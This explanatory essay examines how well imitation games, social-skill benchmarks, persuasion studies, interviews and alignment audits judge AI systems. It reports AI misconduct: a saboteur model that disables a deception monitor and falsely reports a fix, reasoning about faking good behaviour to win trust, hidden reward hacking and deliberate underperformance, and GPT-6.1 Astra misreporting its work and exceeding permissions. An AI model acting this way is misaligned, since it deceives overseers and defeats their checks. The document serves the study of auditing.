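Because five minutes is a short time, the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 new participants, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. With the persona prompt, judges took GPT-5 for the person in 59 per cent of games and Llama in 56 per cent, but ELIZA in only 17 per cent. Within this experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

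Most judges spent their time on subjects that language models handle easily. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were right most often when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. Jones and Bergen point out that the tactics may not be the reason, since more skilful judges may have been more likely to use them. Judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate.

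Segersven and Henttonen expected a model to do worse in Finland. Models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 people completed games in which they questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The researchers summarise this as an identification ratio, which is 1 if every judge is right and 0 if judges do no better than chance:

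$$\frac{17-16}{17+16+3} \approx 0.03.$$

The model needed less help from the researchers than GPT-4.5 had. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the description of the experiment that participants received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only a limit on the length of its answers.

ChatGPT passed by the researchers' criterion because its judges did not do significantly better than chance. But with only 36 verdicts, the true ratio could be from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. The experiment also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA, so it didn't test whether these judges would have caught a poor imitation.

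The judges' reasons are more informative than the overall result. The judges made 178 judgements after individual questions. Those based on language had a ratio of −0.35, meaning they were wrong more often than right. Half the judges began with language, and colloquial Finnish was the most common language cue. Judgements based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, had a ratio of 0.14. Those based on known features of language models had a ratio of 0.29, though the evidence for this figure is borderline.

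Hartwig and Bond found no cue to human lying that judges reliably read in the wrong direction. Colloquial language may be such a cue for AI systems, since a model can write casually on request. Judges' confidence also did not indicate which cues were better. Judges who had looked for signs of a personal life at some point were less sure of their final verdicts than those who had not.

These results are for text, and people may still be able to detect machines in spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogues, and human judges were right 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models that judged the same dialogues averaged 45 per cent, and the best reached 63 per cent. Several models classified most dialogues as conversations between two people.

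### Ability and disposition

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait its users think it measures. Jones and Bergen conclude that the imitation game measures how closely a player matches the judge's idea of a person, which is how a model could do better than real people. Judges often mentioned linguistic style, so someone could dismiss the result as a trick with slang. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks alone could not make a model seem more human than half of its human rivals, as the test requires. The Finnish results suggest that such tricks can help a great deal.

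The game also requires the machine to mislead the judge. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) quotes Jones calling it "a game about lying for the models". A high score is some evidence about a model's disposition, since it shows that the model will deceive people when instructed to. But the players have all agreed to the game, so the score does not settle whether the model would deceive a customer who had not agreed to one.

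SOTOPIA looks closer to a test of trustworthiness because one of its dimensions is whether the agent follows social rules and the law. But the overall score is the average of all seven dimensions. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives the range for achieving a goal as 0 to 10 and the range for social rules as −10 to 0. Suppose that an honest seller of the sofa scores 5 for her goal and 0 for social rules, while a seller who hides a broken leg scores 9 and −2. If their other scores are the same, the dishonest seller's average is higher by

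$$\frac{(9-5)+(-2-0)}{7} \approx 0.29.$$

The score for social rules is therefore worth examining separately when judging trustworthiness. But even that score describes an agent playing an assigned role. A model that haggles ruthlessly because its character would do so is following instructions, like an actor playing a villain. Its performance is better evidence of what a company could get it to do with a similar prompt than of how it treats people when it has no assigned role.

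Training can weaken the measure further. *SOTOPIA-π* used GPT-4's ratings to train agents for these tasks, so it also collected human ratings to check the results. Agents trained this way may score well with GPT-4 for much the same reason that OpenAI's sycophantic update did well with users. Published theory-of-mind items have a similar weakness. A story about hidden keys is easy to memorise, and Jones and Bergen mention the concern that high scores on fixed tests reflect memorisation or shortcuts.

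A judge who could measure an agent's social skill perfectly would still be uncertain how the agent would use that skill. Suppose a patient writes that her chest pain is "probably nothing". An agent that recognises her fear can gently encourage her to see a doctor, or it can use that fear to sell her a supplement, much as the sales assistants that Jiang and colleagues studied exploited customers' money troubles.

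Tests of social competence are better at ruling agents out than at clearing them. Suppose a judge is 70 per cent sure that an agent has the social skill a job requires, and 80 per cent sure that it would use that skill in the customer's interest if it had it. The chance that it will serve the customer well is $0.7 \times 0.8$, or 56 per cent. Passing a flawless test of skill would raise this to 80 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent she needs when the loss would be nine times the benefit. Failing the test would reduce it to zero.

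### Persuasion for good and bad ends

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly measured one social skill, persuasion, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The preprint, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had only chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

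| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinions | Further points by which AI shifted them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had three weeks' notice, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

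The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and appeared almost instantly. When limited to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and persuaded people no better than the coached debaters did. The limits lowered participants' ratings of its arguments about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them, so insight into the listener seems to have mattered less here than the amount of information.

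Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (correlation 0.05). An honest adviser and an equally fluent manipulator would therefore have impressed these participants in much the same way.

The final experiment tested the same ability in charity fundraising. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either a canvasser from a fundraising firm or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

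When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. But a judge usually gives her verdict straight after a session, when the effect of persuasion is strongest.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Their experiments did not test this, and an auditor who expects persuasion may resist it better than a volunteer discussing policy. Still, an AI system that is good at changing people's beliefs about immigration may also be good at changing a judge's beliefs about the system itself.

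### When members of the public replace the test questions

A test with good construct validity can still lack external validity, so its results may not hold outside the test. The gap between results inside and outside the test can be large even for a plain ability such as medical knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They first gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being the patient, and randomly assigned them to use either one of these models or whatever source they would normally use.

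| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than those who relied on their usual sources. In its summary, the team goes further and says that people are "better off" without chatbots, but the lack of improvement does not by itself show that chatbots did harm.

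The models' knowledge did not reach people in conversation. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often did not know what to tell the model, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and good advice came mixed with bad. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes two people who reported symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was correctly told to go to hospital, while the other wrote of a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a darkened room.

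Neither of the usual ways of testing models predicted these failures. The models had done well on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The researchers' simulated users, which are language models instructed to act as patients, got better results than the real participants, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such tests start from a case that has already been described clearly, whereas a patient has to work out how to describe it.

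The participants were not ill, however, and took their symptoms from a script. Someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The three models are also several generations old, and newer ones might ask more questions.

Other people's opinions can also change a model's advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the system sent more than half of emergencies to a check-up within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds that its recommendation would change were 11.7 times higher if family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. If 5 per cent of recommendations would have changed without such comments, about 38 per cent would change with them, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 66 per cent. A test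 of social competence might well reward an agent for listening to the family, because doing so seems considerate.

Testers who replace people with simulated users introduce errors that are hard to correct. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests agents that serve customers. The simulated users gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

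Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a tester could not correct the results by subtracting a constant. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. Replacing one simulated user with another could change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which could easily hide a real difference between two agents.

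Most tests of social competence are also much shorter than the relationships they are supposed to represent. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) put agents through a long series of episodes and found a decline that a single episode would not have shown. Models with a simple form of memory achieved less of their goals as the series went on, while people continued to do well.

Newer agents also do more than converse. The agents that took unauthorised action in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity challenge were working on a technical problem with access to the internet. No imitation game or questionnaire would have given them the opportunity to take that action.

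### What the tests can reveal

Tests of social competence can show that an agent is not good enough for a job. If a model cannot work out that a person will look for an object where she left it, when it was moved without her knowledge, nobody should rely on the model to notice that a customer has misunderstood a contract, whatever its intentions. A failure is stronger evidence when the item is easy and the instructions are clear, since a model may also fail because of an odd format or a poor prompt. For example, GPT-4.5 did badly at the imitation game until its prompt gave it a persona.

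The tests also reveal crude failures quickly. In the 15-minute games, untrained participants identified ELIZA as the machine 83 per cent of the time. A developer could use similar sessions to find a system that ignores what people say or answers every question with another question, and fix it before release.

Laboratory tests of social competence are perhaps most useful for comparing versions of a system under the same conditions. In the five-minute games with the minimal prompt, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person in 50 of 141 games and GPT-4o in 27 of 125. The difference is about 14 percentage points, or 2.5 standard errors if the games were independent, so GPT-4.5 was probably the better imitator even without a persona. Zhou and Zhu likewise found significant differences between models in SOTOPIA, and they identified a set of scenarios that were hard for all of them.

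Comparisons are much less reliable when the conditions change. Among Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 76 per cent of its five-minute games, and GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its 15-minute games. Llama's win rate also fell, from 65 to 56 per cent, although the model had not changed, so the longer session or the new participants may account for about 9 of the 16 points. The remaining 7 points, which might suggest that GPT-5 is a worse imitator, have a standard error of about 8 and could easily be due to chance.

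## Test designs that make a limited interaction more informative

Employers have long judged job applicants from short interviews, and psychologists have compared many of those judgements with how people later performed. Their results suggest several ways to learn more from a short session with an AI system.

### What job interviews reveal

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression, much like a judge who chats freely with an AI system. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes an accidental test of this method. In 1979, a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of impressions from such interviews. By the end of their training and one postgraduate year, these students had done about as well as those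 the school had originally chosen.

Dana and colleagues tested interviews by asking students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict other students' grades for a semester. Each of 76 interviewers questioned another student for 20 minutes. The interviewers also saw the student's courses and previous grade average, and the researchers told them that previous grades were the best statistical predictor. Most of the interviewers then predicted a second student's grades from background information alone. In a follow-up experiment, 64 other students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one.

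The table shows how strongly each kind of prediction correlated with the actual grades:

| Basis of the prediction | Experiment with live interviews | Experiment with recorded interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Previous grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| A judge with background information | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| A judge with background information and an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In the first experiment, people predicted much less accurately after an interview than without one. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which irrelevant details draw attention away from good evidence. That conclusion is weak, because the interviewers had only seven sets of grades to predict and interviews did not reduce accuracy in the second experiment. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* also cites a 2021 paper by Highhouse and colleagues titled "Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect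 in performance prediction". Still, interviews did not significantly improve predictions in either experiment.

The evidence that interviews create unearned confidence is stronger. In 26 of the live interviews, the student being interviewed stopped answering truthfully halfway through and instead said yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviewers did not notice, and they were as likely as other interviewers to say they could infer a lot about the person. Their predictions were no less accurate.

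People who watched the recordings were not much better at spotting random answers, even after the researchers told them that half the interviews were random. They judged 29 of the 32 truthful interviews to be truthful, but also 19 of the 32 random ones. This resembles the truth bias in experiments on lying.

Dana and colleagues think that interviewers can build a coherent story from almost any answers. They describe a job candidate who had been given the wrong time and thought she was early. Her interviewers believed she was 25 minutes late, and one admired how composed she was. Nobody asked a question that would have tested that impression. A judge could similarly read an AI system's short answers as modesty and its long ones as candour.

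Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions about the job and interviewers score the answers against a set standard, work better than less restricted ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-estimated how well this and other methods predict job performance. Researchers can often study only people who got the job, so they adjust their results to estimate how a method would work on all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much.

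*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the new correlations with those from a widely cited 1998 review. The last column below converts the new correlations into the chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates will do the job better, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | Correlation in 1998 review | New correlation | Higher scorer does the job better |
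|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

Structured interviews have the highest average correlation with job performance, but the correlation varies a good deal between workplaces. In about one workplace in ten, it should be below 0.18. The equivalent figure is 0.21 for work samples and roughly zero for unstructured interviews.

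Sackett and colleagues conclude that employers generally do better by sampling the behaviour a job requires than by measuring general traits. For an AI agent that will handle refunds, this means giving it a series of refund requests, with the tools and records it will use, instead of asking about its values. But a work sample, like the cashier's timed trial, may not show typical performance.

### Fixing the questions and the scoring

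An interviewer who improvises can keep asking follow-up questions until the answers fit her impression of the agent. Having the organisers write the questions beforehand prevents this and lets them compare how different agents answer the same question. The organisers should keep the questions private, since a developer could train a model on published ones.

The judge should include some questions whose answers she already knows. Suppose one of the interviewers at Carnegie Mellon had asked five yes-or-no questions about facts on the background sheet. A student answering at random would have got all five right only about once in 32 interviews. With an AI agent, a judge can set a task, ask the agent what it did, and compare its account with the computer's log. An agent that lies only when it expects nobody to check would still pass, so the judge should mix these questions with others and not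 reveal which answers she can verify.

Organisers can also ask people who did not talk to the agent to score the transcripts. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who talked with a speaker were more inclined to believe the speaker but no more accurate. An agent also aims its flattery at the person it is talking to, so the flattery may persuade an outsider less. But the people who watched recorded interviews mistook most of the random answers for truthful ones, so using outside raters only partly solves the problem. Organisers could also include unlabelled transcripts from agents they know to be honest or dishonest, to measure how often each rater is wrong.

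Raters should score cues by a stated rule instead of giving an overall impression. Dana and colleagues cite a long line of research in which statistical rules have nearly always predicted at least as well as expert judgement. Similarly, in the detective game with two chatbots, a simple regression on the chatbots' style identified the deceiver far more often than the players did.

Free conversation may still reveal something important that no rule covers. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts broken legs, because someone who usually goes to the cinema probably won't go tonight if he has just broken his leg. Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting broken legs that rules miss, they would predict better than the rules do. Dana and colleagues point out that Meehl was counting all errors as equally important. A judge who makes more mistakes about ordinary agents could still be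 useful if she catches the one that would do serious damage. Judges could therefore score the usual cues by the rule and report anything alarming separately, quoting the passage so that others can check it.

A human candidate remembers the first interview, but a developer can start many copies of a model with no memory of earlier sessions. A judge can then ask each copy the same question while changing one detail, such as whether the user claims to work for the developer. This can reveal a lapse that happens only occasionally or only with certain users. Agreement among the copies does not show that they are honest, because they all had the same training. It also takes about 300 sessions without a lapse to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

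### Why more judges help less than expected

Organisers might hope that judges' mistakes will cancel out if they use enough judges. Suppose that $k$ judges each estimate how trustworthy an agent is, that each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. To find the variance of their average error, add the $k$ variances and the $k(k-1)$ covariances, then divide by $k^2$:

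$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. The table gives the results for $\rho = 0.5$ and the typical error in points if a single judge is typically off by 10 on a 100-point scale.

| Judges | Variance of average error, $\rho = 0.5$ | Typical error, $\rho = 0.5$ | Typical error if judges were independent |
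|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.000\sigma^2$ | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | $0.550\sigma^2$ | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | $0.505\sigma^2$ | 7.1 | 1.0 |

Judges share errors when they read the same transcript or warm to the same friendly manner. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging any number of judges is no more accurate than averaging two whose errors are independent. Organisers might reduce the correlation to 0.1 by using separate sessions and giving judges different information. The average of ten such judges would have an error variance of $0.19\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's error, compared with $0.505\sigma^2$ for 100 judges whose errors correlate at 0.5.

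Adding judges helps more when they are looking for something they can prove. If one of ten investigators finds that a model has a hidden objective and can demonstrate it, the other nine can check her evidence, so it doesn't matter that they missed it.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers need models with known faults to test how good investigators are at finding them. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed this method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained their model to conceal that it pursued high scores in training instead of what its developers wanted, a behavior called reward hacking. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

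People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that played the game Marks and colleagues had given to people. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the computations inside a model. The investigator found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

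Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to winning. Anthropic had also developed the investigator on this game, so it might do less well elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

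AuditBench measures more precisely how much conversation alone can reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being loyal to a particular country. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess.

An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

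The most useful additions were unusual ways of prompting the model, combined with a second AI system that wrote many varied prompts:

| Tool added to conversation | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

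None of these methods requires access to a model's internals, but most chat windows do not offer them. All three did better than conversation alone only when the second AI system wrote the prompts. Otherwise they did about the same.

Tools that examined or altered the models' internals had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

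One tool altered a model's internals to make it more honest, but it reduced the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them. An auditor who adds a tool should therefore test whether it helps her reach the right conclusion, even if it produces interesting evidence.

Conversation worked well for behaviours that showed up in ordinary replies, such as flattery. It rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but behaved normally with everyone else, because a judge would see the behaviour only if she happened to say she worked there. When the investigator had such models write the user's next message, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. This clue led the investigator to the hidden behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts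 on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

These success rates show how little a clean audit may prove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that an auditor would find it 35.5 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.645}{0.1 \times 0.645 + 0.9} \approx 6.7\%.$$

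With the best tool, it would fall to about 4.5 per cent. Even this figure rests on an unsupported assumption, because AuditBench did not measure false alarms. Every model it tested had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator always made ten guesses.

### An audit with innocent models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company and compared them with two benign versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

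The auditor identified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give this result about one time in 32. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one auditor and a small set of models, and some of the sabotage was blatant. When asked to repair a program that monitored AI systems for deception, one sabotaging model disabled the program's detection functions and reported that it was fixed.

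The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts usually flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the averages hid this evidence because all the models, including the benign ones, sometimes misbehaved erratically. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. An audit should therefore report its worst cases as well as its averages, and someone should read those cases.

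One transcript shows why reading only an agent's replies can mislead a judge. An employee claiming emergency authority told a saboteur model to release another AI model outside the company. The saboteur looked up the employee's override code, found that it did not exist, and refused. This alone would probably have impressed a judge. But in its written reasoning, the saboteur referred to its "actual hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. It considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing could win it trust and more freedom to do damage later.

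The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing. A model that had learned to conceal its aims might have refused in the same words without writing anything incriminating. The researchers suggest testing models like that next, along with models that sabotage work more subtly or behave well when they recognise an audit.

Making audits harder to recognise is possible but difficult. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. This raised their measure of how closely the test transcripts resembled real use from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but the models' rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The less realistic audits may already have measured reward hacking accurately, or the improved ones may still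 have been too easy to recognise.

### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

Auditors may find a planted objective more easily than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with brief extra training aimed at it, and they cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A tendency picked up gradually from many different tasks could be spread more widely through the model. Anthropic likewise warns that artificial behaviours may not be representative of those in real models.

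Real faults could also be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers trained many of the models with planted faults to resist questioning, but a real model may not have been trained to hide a particular fault. Millions of users would have a chance to notice a fault that shows in ordinary replies. OpenAI saw that something was wrong with its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it.

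Auditing games can be informative even if planted and natural faults are not equally hard to find. If an auditor often misses planted behaviours, there is little reason to rely on her to find subtler ones. Success is less informative. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a method could work well on one kind of model and fail on another, so they recommend testing methods on models trained in many different ways.

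Auditors have also found behaviours that no one planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which probes a model in hundreds of conversations, found several in the company's Claude 4 models, including a tendency towards what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But no one has a complete list of a real model's faults, so these discoveries do not show what share the agent missed. On test models, where Anthropic did have such a list, the agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, and people had to review many transcripts to confirm them.

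### Evidence from use

In the first experiment by Dana and colleagues, students' previous grades were a better guide to their later grades than any interview. A record of how an AI system has behaved in real use should likewise count for more than an impression from a session, but a new system has no such record. A developer can start to build one by releasing the system to a few users first and expanding access only if it behaves well.

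Such a staged release can reveal faults too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a system does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. There is a 97 per cent chance that 300 test conversations will include no harmful act. If 1,000 early users have 30 conversations each, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one conversation will include one. But if users notice and report only one harmful act in ten, the chance that the developer receives a report is only about 26 per cent. The developer therefore needs to examine records of what the system did as well as users' complaints.

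Staged release limits the damage from faults that people can detect and reverse. It protects much less well if a single act could be disastrous, or if a system with a hidden objective behaves well until it has more power.

Outside evaluators could help interpret these records. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator with long-term access could follow a model from training to use, instead of judging it from a few sessions that the developer arranged. The auditing games suggest that her findings would depend heavily on whether she could search training data and prompt the model in unusual ways. She would also need the freedom to publish unwelcome results, because otherwise the developer could still control the assessment by suppressing them.

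Even outsiders with good access could misjudge how often a fault will matter. In a cross-evaluation exercise between developers, Anthropic looked for the most concerning actions models might take if given the opportunity. It did not measure how likely those opportunities were. This is a reasonable way to find dangerous tendencies, but an evaluator would need records of real use to estimate how often people will encounter them.

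Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests exposed a serious fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company cancelled the planned October release because the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions.

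A tester can catch this kind of deception by comparing a model's account with its actions. A user who read only a fluent summary of completed work might have no reason to doubt it. The tests also gave the model a chance to exceed its permissions, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. Asking the model whether it respected limits would have been a much weaker test.

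The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Persistence helps an agent that stays within its limits, but it can make one that ignores them more dangerous. A score that averaged persistence with staying within limits could have hidden the problem. Testers would not have found it from the predecessor's record either, because the new model was worse in the respects that led OpenAI to cancel the release.

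The case shows that internal tests can uncover an important fault and that a company will sometimes act on the result even to its own disadvantage, but not how many faults such tests miss. Neither Rai nor NDTV Profit gives the rates of deception or the threshold that OpenAI used, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to passing.

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI plans to train the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra further for future versions. If that training rewards good results on the tests that Astra failed, OpenAI will need to check later versions on other tasks.
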